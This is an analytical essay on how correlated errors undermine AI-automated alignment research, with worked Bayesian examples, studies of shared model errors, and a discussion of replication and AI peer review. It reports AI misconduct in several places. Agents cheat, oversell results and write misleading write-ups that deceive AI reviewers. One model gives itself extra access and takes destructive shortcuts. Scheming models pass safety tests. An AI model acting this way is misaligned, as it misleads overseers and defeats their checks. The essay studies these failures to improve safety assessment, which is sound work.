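Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose each paper reports that Agent N+1 passed a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and a scheming model with probability 0.3. Each pass then triples the odds that Agent N+1 is safe, and ten passes multiply them by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If the odds start even, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002%.

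Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same assumption. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, it is the persona selection model, a theory on which training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the assumption is false, the tests can't detect scheming, and a scheming model passes each one with probability 0.9, just as a safe model does. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, then

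P(ten passes | scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

P(ten passes | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349.

The ten papers together now have a likelihood ratio of about 10, so the probability of scheming is about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first estimate, although the test results are the same.

| Papers, all passed | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability of scheming with a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false |
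|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 20 | less than 0.0000001% | 9.1% |

More papers of the same kind barely help because each pass makes the next one less surprising. A scheming model has a 36% chance of passing the first test. If it passes, it has a 45% chance of passing the second, and if it keeps passing, its chances on the next three are 60%, 75% and 84%. By the eleventh test the chance is almost 90%, the same as for a safe model, so the result no longer helps tell them apart.

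The ten passes raise the probability that the tests don't work from 10% to 18%, because every kind of model passes tests that cannot catch a schemer.

Doubting each paper separately is not enough. Suppose a careful reader allows for a 10% chance that each paper rests on a false assumption, but doesn't notice that all the papers share the same one. The reader would lower each ratio from 3 to 2.5 and still put the probability of scheming at about 0.01%.

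Varying the assumptions would help much more. If five papers depended on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, ten passes would reduce the probability of scheming to about 1%. Testing the original assumption until the doubt about it fell from 10% to 1% would have about the same effect, which no number of extra papers relying on that assumption could achieve.

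### Agents, reviewers and research methods

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated uncertainty. The first is the agents, since copies of a model have the same weights, and even different models may have similar training data and architectures. Agents trained with the same reward model may also all have inherited its biases. The second is human reviewers, who share blind spots. The third is that papers share methods, assumptions and concepts, whoever writes them.

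Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique for reading a model's internal signals. Others may not show up even when someone compares every pair of papers. For example, if you toss two fair coins, you can record whether the first landed heads, whether the second did, and whether the two matched. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Results from a group of papers can also depend on each other as a group even if every pair is independent.

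The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 becomes able to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not fails at the same time. Those papers might have looked independent for all earlier models, because the assumption had always been true and so never caused an error.

People could reduce the problem by relying on fewer papers. If one experiment settled whether a model was scheming, people wouldn't need to combine results. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses which few papers matter, people have to trust its choice. They also propose having agents periodically produce a small set of new results that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the small set alone, and developers would score the set by how accurate the predictions were. The small set would be easier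 for people to check, but a good score would only mean that it matched the original research. If the original conclusions all rested on a false assumption, the small set could score well and still repeat the mistake.

### What a thousand results are worth

Statisticians often describe the loss from correlation as an effective sample size. Suppose n results have the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is

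(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

An average of m independent results would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 results and a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the effective number of independent results is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10. The first 100 results are worth about 9, so the other 900 add less than one. However many results agents produce, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. This matters for automated research because agents can easily produce more results, but running more copies of the same agent doesn't lower ρ.

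The formula can still understate the danger. In the ten-paper example, the results for a scheming model have a correlation of about 0.14, so the ten papers have an effective sample size of 4.4. An analyst who treated them as 4.4 independent papers, each with a ratio of 2.5, would put the probability of scheming at about 1.7% instead of 9%. The formula describes how much an average varies, while the main risk in the example is that all ten tests are useless at once. An analyst needs to know what could make the results fail together, and a single correlation does not show this.

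### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Nobody has measured how strongly agents' errors are correlated when they do alignment research. The nearest evidence is from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time in the larger group, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs did, but so did accurate models from different companies.

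*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar trend in 130 models. The models agreed more than their accuracy alone would predict, and this excess agreement rose with capability. When models judged written answers from other models, they gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An agent that reviews research by a similar agent might therefore approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

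Many developers use panels of models as judges, so we can estimate how much a second or third opinion adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

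When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

The result is similar for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges made from five small open models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Still, the three stronger models' majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges (counting ties as errors). Correlation limits how much a second opinion adds, but a developer would be wrong to choose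 weaker judges just because their errors are less correlated.

The cause of the similarity between models' errors is less clear. Kohli found that models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families, and the most similar pair was a Claude and a Gemini model. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked labels on products for sale, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The 21 judge set-ups in that study were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel did better than any single judge. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models on preference data and found that their errors became slightly less correlated. This goes against the idea that such training makes models err alike, but the training was short and used only one method.

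A low measured correlation between judges can also be falsely reassuring. In a controlled experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that judges with a common bias failed together on some examples. When this affected 20% of the examples, only 79% of the verdicts with the strongest agreement were right. Yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the estimated effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The researchers chose these failures, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are. But it shows that a developer can't establish that the evidence is independent just by measuring a low average correlation.

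Most of these tasks offer a few fixed answers, and a tempting wrong answer can mislead people as well as models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Research offers many more ways to be wrong, which could make errors less alike. But a research programme may use many copies of one agent, which are probably more alike than models from different companies.

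Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' research will be more correlated than human research, but the evidence for this is still limited. Kohli estimated that ten human judges provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, about twice as many as the nine models. But he treated the people as interchangeable and counted their own majority view as the correct answer, which favours them. Anthropic's April study of weak-to-strong supervision provides some evidence from research itself, since agents without assigned starting directions soon settled on similar ideas.

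### Safety methods that fail together

The same arithmetic applies to the techniques that make a model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined defence in depth, the use of several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and nine of them would be redundant.

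Dung and Mai then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. The conditions included a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends to be aligned from early in training, and tasks that are as hard to judge as to do. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models are reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with an AI giving the feedback, and weak-to-strong training. They share almost all their weaknesses, differing only in that AI systems could collude to defeat the last two. A safety assessment that cites success with all three therefore has less support than it seems to.

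Other pairs of techniques have fewer failure conditions in common. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai think only one condition on their list threatens both, which is that a model may generalise dangerously from its alignment training. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques, so even a varied set of protections could fail together.

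They reached these judgements by argument, without experiments, and call the analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which people break tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and train stronger ones on the results. In the text they warn of deception and collusion, but their table lists neither as a weakness. The analysis is more useful for choosing which overlaps to investigate than for estimating the chance that several methods fail at once.

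### Drawing the connections in a belief network

A Bayesian belief network records which pieces of evidence depend on what. Each uncertain statement is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Every node has a table with its probability for each combination of outcomes of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete set of outcomes, and from these probabilities a computer can work out the probability of scheming given the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues mention a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to use such networks in safety cases.

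The ten-paper example needs one node for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the shared assumption holds, and ten for the test results. Arrows run from the first two nodes to each result. Each result's table gives a 30% chance of a pass when the model is scheming and the assumption holds, and a 90% chance in the other three cases. The network then gives a 9% probability of scheming. It also makes the assumption explicit, so a reviewer can question the 10% chance that it fails or suggest a test that doesn't depend on it.

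If nobody has thought of the assumption, the network has no node for it. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that two things are independent, but the diagram doesn't show whether anyone checked that claim. The network would again give about 0.002%, and a reviewer could find no mistake in the calculation.

Developers could add a node for an unknown flaw common to all the evidence. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and there is a 5% chance of a flaw that makes every test useless. Then no number of passed tests would bring the probability of scheming below about 4.8%. This prevents absurdly low estimates, but the result now depends almost entirely on the 5%, which nobody can measure. Someone has to judge how likely it is that the whole field has missed something, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to be unreliable at this kind of judgement. Oversight schemes that split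 a hard question into smaller ones face the same difficulty when they recombine the answers.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

A reader who commented on the paper compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments. The safest claims lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted, so their value depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. To estimate this, analysts used a formula called the Gaussian copula, which combines the risks of individual loans with the correlations between them.

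The analysts did account for correlation, but according to the commenter, they estimated it from a period when house prices had only risen. A borrower in difficulty could then usually sell the house or refinance the loan, so few defaulted at the same time. When prices fell across the country, many borrowers lost these options together, and models that had been reasonable for the earlier conditions became catastrophically wrong.

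Safety researchers could make the same mistake even with a well-designed belief network. They would have to estimate the connections between tests using models that could not yet deceive researchers on those tests. If a later model could deceive them, tests that had previously given wrong results separately might all give wrong results together. Researchers would have no data on this from earlier models, just as the analysts had no data on a nationwide fall in prices.

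The commenter doubted that better ways of combining evidence would have prevented the crisis, because the people doing the work had no incentive to question their framing of the problem. The commenter also mentioned airliners of the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified. Human factors specialists from outside the engineering teams identified the problem as pilots' confusion about which mode the automation was in. If the comparison holds, a developer should have people outside the research programme look for shared assumptions, since more agents trained in the same way would probably accept the same framing.

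### If readers discount AI-generated research

Another commenter raised probably the strongest objection to this part of the argument, which is that people usually trust delegated work less than their own and allow for this when they read it. If there were a lot of mediocre AI research, they would notice some bad papers, realise there were others they couldn't identify, and change their minds less in response to all of them. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would be lost progress. People would stay close to what they already believed, which might look like miscalibration to someone who had started with a different view.

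If this is right, automated research would mostly fail visibly, and the developer could decline to deploy the next agent.

Discounting each paper separately delays false confidence but doesn't prevent it, because agents can write enough papers to overcome the discount. Suppose a sceptical reader of the papers in the example halves each likelihood ratio, from 3 to 1.5. The reader puts the probability of scheming at 1.7% after ten passes and 0.03% after twenty, although the right answer is still about 9%. Even a reader who allows each paper a ratio of only 1.1 would reach 0.007% after 100 papers. To avoid this, readers have to limit the combined ratio they allow for all the papers, however many there are. In the example, the right limit is about 10.

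People are more likely to set such a limit if they have seen similar research fail or know which assumptions the current research rests on. They are less likely to do so if papers using different methods seem to confirm one another and nobody has found the flaw they share. Automation bias may also lead them to set the limit too high.

Discounting AI-written research also leaves readers close to their original views, which is safe only if those views were cautious. A developer who already thinks scheming is very unlikely could ignore all the research and deploy the model anyway. If the same developer discounts worrying papers more heavily than reassuring ones, the research will make them more confident even when the evidence as a whole is neutral. Lost progress is therefore more likely where the developer must show a model is safe before deploying it, and where the people who decide can wait.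 False confidence is more likely where deployment goes ahead unless someone finds a problem.

Someone who replied to the objection had built a prototype tool to make agents' research easier to trust. It showed each project's hypothesis, a one-click script to repeat the work, and any assumptions or datasets the project shared with others. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, readers could see at once which results depended on it. Such a tool could help readers decide which papers to count together, at least when someone has recorded the connection. The developer had not yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

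## How an undetected error passes from one model generation to the next

A developer that wrongly judges Agent N+1 safe will deploy it, and Agent N+1 will then help assess Agent N+2. If Agent N+1 is scheming, it can sabotage that assessment, so an unintentional error in one assessment can lead to deliberate sabotage of the next.

An error can also be passed on even if Agent N+1 happens to be safe. Suppose Agent N writes a test for scheming that no model could fail. Agent N+1 passes, the developer deploys it, and it behaves well. The test seems to have a good record, so the developer trusts the result more when Agent N+1 uses the same test on Agent N+2. The error does no harm until the developer builds a model that schemes and the test fails to catch it.

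### A mistake that affected three Claude models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a training error that persisted across several models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but it becomes less informative if training rewards reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. In about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the chain of thought. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

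According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, checking 100 random samples would probably have been enough to find the mistake, if the person checking knew what to look for. The mistake affected 8% of episodes, so a random sample of 100 would miss all the affected ones only about 0.02% of the time. An earlier leak in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

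Later models may inherit the effects of the error. Early in training, Anthropic teaches each new model with transcripts from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones. Redwood Research warns that a habit of leaving things out of the chain of thought could partly pass on in this way, though nobody has shown that it did. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed its models' reasoning, and its risk assessment relied little on reading that reasoning. The company judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

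The risk update covers misaligned actions by Mythos Preview and explicitly excludes the model's honest mistakes, so it does not estimate how likely the model is to mislead safety researchers by accident.

### Metrics that agents design

In the experiments so far, people designed the metrics and agents tried to improve the scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design metrics too. They think that these metrics will be more likely than human-designed ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot, and that each flaw will spread to all later research that optimises the metric.

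An agent might measure honesty by having a judge model rate answers, but the judge might also give higher marks for a confident tone. If honesty and tone count equally toward the score, and both vary between training methods independently, by the same amount and with a normal distribution, then on average half of the winning method's lead comes from tone. Other agents might then use the score to choose training data or to check whether a new lie detector works, and they could inherit the flaw even if they work carefully.

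Updating the judge could make the flaw worse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI systems that modify themselves, warns that updating a judge on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. In the example, those outputs are unusually confident, so a judge that learned from them would favour confidence even more.

Metrics designed by people can also mislead a whole field, but an agent can design a metric, optimise it and write up the results before any person has examined the metric.

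### The chance of an error over ten generations

Suppose that each safety assessment has a 5% chance of containing a critical error that nobody detects, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in ten assessments is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

To keep the total to 5%, each assessment could have only about a 0.5% chance of such an error. The 5% is invented.

Correlation between errors reduces the number of programmes that fail. If all the errors come from one flaw shared by every assessment, only 5% of programmes contain an error, but in those programmes all ten assessments are wrong. A more realistic example includes both shared and separate errors, with a 4% chance of a shared flaw that makes every assessment wrong and, without that flaw, about a 1% chance of a separate error in each. Any one assessment still has about a 5% chance of being wrong.

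If a single wrong assessment leads directly to catastrophe, the correlated programmes are safer. But some errors may stay harmless for a while, which gives later generations time to find them. The last two rows of the table assume that three later generations check for each error before it can do harm, and that none of them can detect a shared flaw.

| Over ten assessments | Independent errors | Mostly shared | Entirely shared |
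|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| Chance that the next assessment is wrong if this one is | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance that an error survives if each generation finds half of the visible ones | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an error survives if each generation finds three quarters of the visible ones | 0.8% | 4% | 5% |

Better checking by later generations greatly reduces the risk from independent errors and barely affects the risk from shared ones.

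The error rate may also change from one generation to the next. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI systems that people rely on are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects. If the error rate started at 5% and halved with each generation, the total risk over ten independent assessments would be about 10%. If it instead rose by a fifth each time, perhaps because more capable models are harder to assess, the total risk would be 76%.

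Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. He tentatively puts the chance that AI systems with a good start would manage the risks at more than 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But he assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with other problems that make behavioural tests very misleading, such as models recognising when they are being tested. An undetected error could lead a developer to believe wrongly that it had dealt with these problems.

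### Whether later generations would notice

Errors need not accumulate if someone keeps correcting them. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) compares this to driving. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A driver who planned every movement in advance and then closed their eyes would soon crash, because small errors compound, but one who watches the road can keep adjusting. To correct models in the same way, the developer has to be able to see where they are heading. If the metric used to judge this is wrong, each adjustment may steer the models further off course.

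A more capable successor might spot a flaw that its predecessor missed. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as capability increases, so a successor may be more likely to miss the same flaws. A successor could also acquire its predecessor's faults through training data. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cites research on subliminal learning, in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not explicitly show the trait.

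Greenblatt has seen errors persist even within a single project. In Redwood Research's account of his work with Claude models, an agent that continued a project often failed to mention that an earlier agent had cheated. He thinks this was partly because misleading write-ups had convinced the later agent. Some write-ups also deceived AI reviewers he had told to look for that kind of cheating. Much of the misconduct was overselling or cheating, but a write-up that was sincere but mistaken could convince the next agent in the same way.

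Changing the tests along with the models may help. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates a population of models that inherit beliefs with random changes and reproduce according to their test results. Only the combination of improving the evaluators and adapting the tests significantly improved all three outcomes: model fitness, the share of deceptive beliefs and the strength of genuine good values. A simulation can't show that real evaluators would improve fast enough.

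### Wentworth's scenario

"Slop" often means AI-generated work that looks fine at first glance but is worthless. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how slop could lead to human extinction even if no AI is scheming.

In his scenario, a laboratory builds an AI that greatly speeds up research but is much weaker than a superintelligence. The alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence, and it produces slop. The team has only worked on weaker models and cannot safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so it mistakes the slop for a solution. The laboratory applies the supposed solution and lets the AI improve itself, and if anyone discovers the mistake, they do so too late.

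Wentworth thinks the obvious precautions could fail too. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but arguments that satisfy the team are easier to find than a real solution. Someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its research could still be wrong. With several generations between the first AI and superintelligence, each one must also get its successor to solve the next alignment problem, so the whole process can fail if a single generation only appears to succeed.

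Wentworth considers this the median path to extinction but gives no probabilities for the individual steps. The scenario also depends on his view that superintelligence is extremely dangerous unless people first solve some hard technical problems.

An AI could be good enough to build its successor without being good enough to align it. One objection is that an AI that produces slop about alignment should also produce slop about how to improve itself, and so never reach superintelligence. The researcher Abram Demski answered that developers can quickly test which improvements work and discard the rest. They can't so easily test the long-term effects of those improvements.

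### Would the laboratory find out in time?

A reader asked Wentworth whether the laboratory would first test its AI on problems with checkable answers, since an AI that solved long-standing puzzles in physics or biology could clearly produce more than slop. Wentworth replied that he expected the same AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop about alignment. Where evaluators can't check the answer, training rewards work that appeals to their biases.

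In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer suggests a more demanding test, in which developers withhold data from after 2020 and see whether agents can make superhuman forecasts and discover key results in major fields. Passing would show that an agent can do good research, but an agent could also pass if it reasoned carefully where training had rewarded correct answers and persuasively where training had rewarded approval. Greenblatt's experience supports Wentworth on this point, since the models he used misbehaved mostly on work that was hard to check.

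Another reader argued that an AI at least as good at alignment research as he was would know when it was producing slop. Wentworth disagreed, saying that a language model might write expert research in response to one prompt and mediocre research in response to another. In the second case it would be imitating less competent people, and would have no particular reason to think about what an expert would have written. Even if it could recognise slop, that would help only if it was trying to avoid it.

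Current models seem to recognise some of their own failures, since those Greenblatt used usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked. But when an AI reviewer pointed out missing parts, they often made excuses, such as calling the gap a documented limitation, and the reviewer often accepted them. A developer that leaves most of the reviewing to AI systems may therefore hear fewer admissions. The reader's argument is stronger for an agent that is trying to do what its operators want, because it should report every fault it knows about. However, even that agent can't report that an assumption is false if it believes the assumption is true.

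Small steps between models may still give people warning, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly supports this. The company acknowledged that when it first deployed the model internally, it was unaware of the level of risk the model posed. The most concerning behaviour appeared during this early use, not in Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic learned before the model's wider release that its initial judgement had been too optimistic, and it added training that penalised the model for giving itself extra access or taking destructive shortcuts.

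This works only if the error leads to behaviour that someone notices. The leak of the chains of thought affected three models without causing an obvious failure.

Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview is probably safe because of its continuity with earlier models. Those models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals in heavy use, so Anthropic would expect to have seen signs of any they had. It saw none, which suggests that similar training produces models without such goals. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier models and their predecessors. The argument will weaken further once models can hide their goals, because the absence of signs will then be weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous goals.

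### Demski's case for more reliable reasoning

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Demski proposes that if slop is a major danger, making AI systems reason more reliably is itself safety work. He found that models' proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that he needed longer to find the errors in newer models' proofs. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but his concern that their work becomes convincing faster than it becomes correct also applies to research without formal checks.

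He wants AI systems whose reasoning has four properties:

- Its values influence its reasoning about everything relevant, including subjects like programming that seem to have little to do with morality.
- It uses what it knows in every context where the knowledge matters.
- It follows the reasons to a conclusion and corrects its mistakes, instead of looking for arguments to defend an answer.
- It knows what it doesn't know, and this affects what it says.

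He suggests using ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory of assigning probabilities to statements that no one has yet proved or disproved. He calls the whole proposal conjectural.

Demski expects this work to speed up capabilities as well. Safety researchers would usually see that as a reason to keep the work secret, but he thinks the leading laboratories will race ahead anyway and would do less harm with AI systems that make fewer mistakes. He is especially worried about systems that do very well on everything people can test and fail abruptly just beyond it. People would assume the systems were still competent there, and the systems might assume so too. If performance declined more gradually, people would be more likely to notice.

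A commenter objected that the ability to understand complex subjects correctly is the main thing AI still needs to become a dangerous superintelligence, so reducing slop would bring the danger and useful safety research forward by the same amount. Another commenter, trying to reconstruct Demski's argument, had in mind work that would advance safety by three days and dangerous capabilities by one. Neither ratio is based on measurements.

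The commenter who raised the objection also thought that a laboratory might build superintelligence even if its AI admitted it could not solve alignment. Demski agreed that his proposal depends on laboratories taking such an admission seriously. If they do, an AI that knows the limits of its knowledge lets them see a failure that would otherwise have been an undetected error.

In the earlier calculation, reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% per assessment would cut the risk over ten independent assessments from 40% to just under 10%. But to confirm the lower error rate, developers would have to measure how reliably the AI reasons about questions whose answers they cannot check. An AI that had only learned to sound suitably uncertain might seem just as reliable to them.

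## Checking individual results: replication, held-out tests and planted errors

Many research errors start in a single study, where a developer can look for them before anyone builds on the result. Most checks compare the study with something else, such as a second run of the code, new data or an earlier plan. These checks miss errors that affect both the study and what it is compared with.

### Rerunning the code and repeating the study

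The easiest check is to rerun an agent's code on the same data. This catches numbers that the agent invented or copied wrongly. Rerunning it with new random starting values also catches results that came from a lucky run. But a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong result again. One such mistake is data leakage, in which a program is trained on information that should appear only in the test, so its score comes out too high. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding mistakes of this kind, cites a survey that documented leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields.

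In a replication from the written method, another researcher or agent gets only the paper, writes new code and checks whether it produces the same result. This can reveal bugs in the original code and places where the code does something other than what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 such mismatches from real projects. In one, the paper describes adjusting a network's internal signals by two learned quantities, but the code also restricts both to between 0 and 1. The code runs normally, so a reader would credit the result to the method in the paper, which nobody had tested.

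Of the 92 mismatches, 50 came from people who had tried to reproduce published work. About half of those 50 were important steps in the code that the paper never mentioned. AI models that compared the paper with the code had the most trouble with such omissions, so this kind of comparison cannot fully replace replication.

A replication repeats any flaw in the method. If an honesty test rewards a confident tone, a faithful copy will too. If a copy of the original agent runs the replication, it may also fill gaps in the description with the same unstated choices, and the two results will then agree because of those choices rather than because the finding is correct.

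Developers also need a way to tell whether an agent has replicated a study properly. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that PaperBench, a benchmark for rebuilding the code behind a paper, relies on expensive grading criteria that people write separately for each paper. Some cheaper evaluations check only whether the code runs or how well it performs, and code can do well on both while implementing a different method from the paper's.

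Comparing a paper with its code takes less work than repeating the study. Models rarely raised false alarms, but the best of the 22 tested found only 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches. On 20 papers that the researchers examined closely, about 95% of the mismatches Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were genuine, but it found only 41% of the 129 known ones.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, did better by making agents search in both directions. Some agents start from the paper and look for each step in the code, while others start from the code and look for steps the paper should have mentioned. Further rounds of discussion and filtering remove trivial differences and misreadings. Using GPT-5.4, the system found 80.4% of the same 92 mismatches, and about 94% of its reports were correct. A single GPT-5.4 agent found 58.7%, and letting several agents debate raised this only to 59.8%, so the gain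 came from dividing up the search rather than from consulting more agents.

This kind of check could have exposed the undisclosed data substitutions that Luo and colleagues found in automated research systems.

### Hidden data and fixed plans

A held-out test uses data that the agent could not see or optimise against. It catches overfitting and much of the luck from picking the best of many attempts, so the hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's second study were more informative than the agents' own scores. As Anthropic's April study showed, the test becomes less reliable when agents use its scores to choose between methods, and it does not detect shortcuts that also work on the hidden data.

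A held-out test can still be valid when an agent breaks the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents broke a task's rules about data, but none of them saw the held-out data. The final score could therefore still measure how well the delivered model worked, but not whether the agent had followed the rules when building it.

In a safety assessment, it is hard to find the right data to hold out. A developer can hold out a few hundred honesty questions, but it has no record of how the new model behaves when it could do serious harm.

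Before seeing any results, researchers can also write down their hypotheses, how they will measure the outcome, how large the experiment will be and what results would count against their hypotheses. Suppose an agent tests a worthless training method on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent has to name one measure beforehand, the chance that this measure shows an improvement is 5%.

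A written plan also makes departures from it visible. The persona agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study planned to compare three methods but dropped two of them after a quick test of the first. A reviewer with the plan could have asked why. But choosing a bad measure in advance doesn't make it any better, and an agent could run dozens of trials before it writes the plan. Developers can prevent such early trials more easily than a journal can, because they can log everything an agent does.

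Someone also has to notice when a study has no preregistered plan. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak deleted a psychology paper's statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported every measure. None of the AI systems that reviewed the altered paper pointed out either omission.

### A second agent told to refute the first

A developer can give another agent the paper, and ideally the code and full records, and instruct it to show that the result is wrong. This agent could in principle catch any kind of error. The best evidence on how many errors it would catch comes from AI systems that review scientific papers.

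These systems have improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) collected 91 errors from published papers, each serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found about a fifth of them. A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) reported that the tool found 26 of 29 errors from the same collection. The tool splits a paper into parts, spends more computation on the difficult ones and merges the findings. A single call to the same underlying model found 16 of the 29. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

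The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest. Google's researchers, who were evaluating their own product, used only errors in equations and proofs, which were already o3's strongest category. Their grading was also less strict than the original, because they accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

Other researchers plant errors in papers and count how many a system finds. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one checker on 90 planted errors and had people verify the problems it reported in published AI papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and also ran the reviewers on unaltered copies to count false alarms. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology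 papers.

| Study | Known errors | Found by the best system | Reports that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real, ten fields | 21% | 94% matched no known error |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, equations and proofs | 90% | Not reported for these papers |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 planted | 60% | 17% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | 72% | Not measured, but a common complaint from users |
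| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% | 13% |

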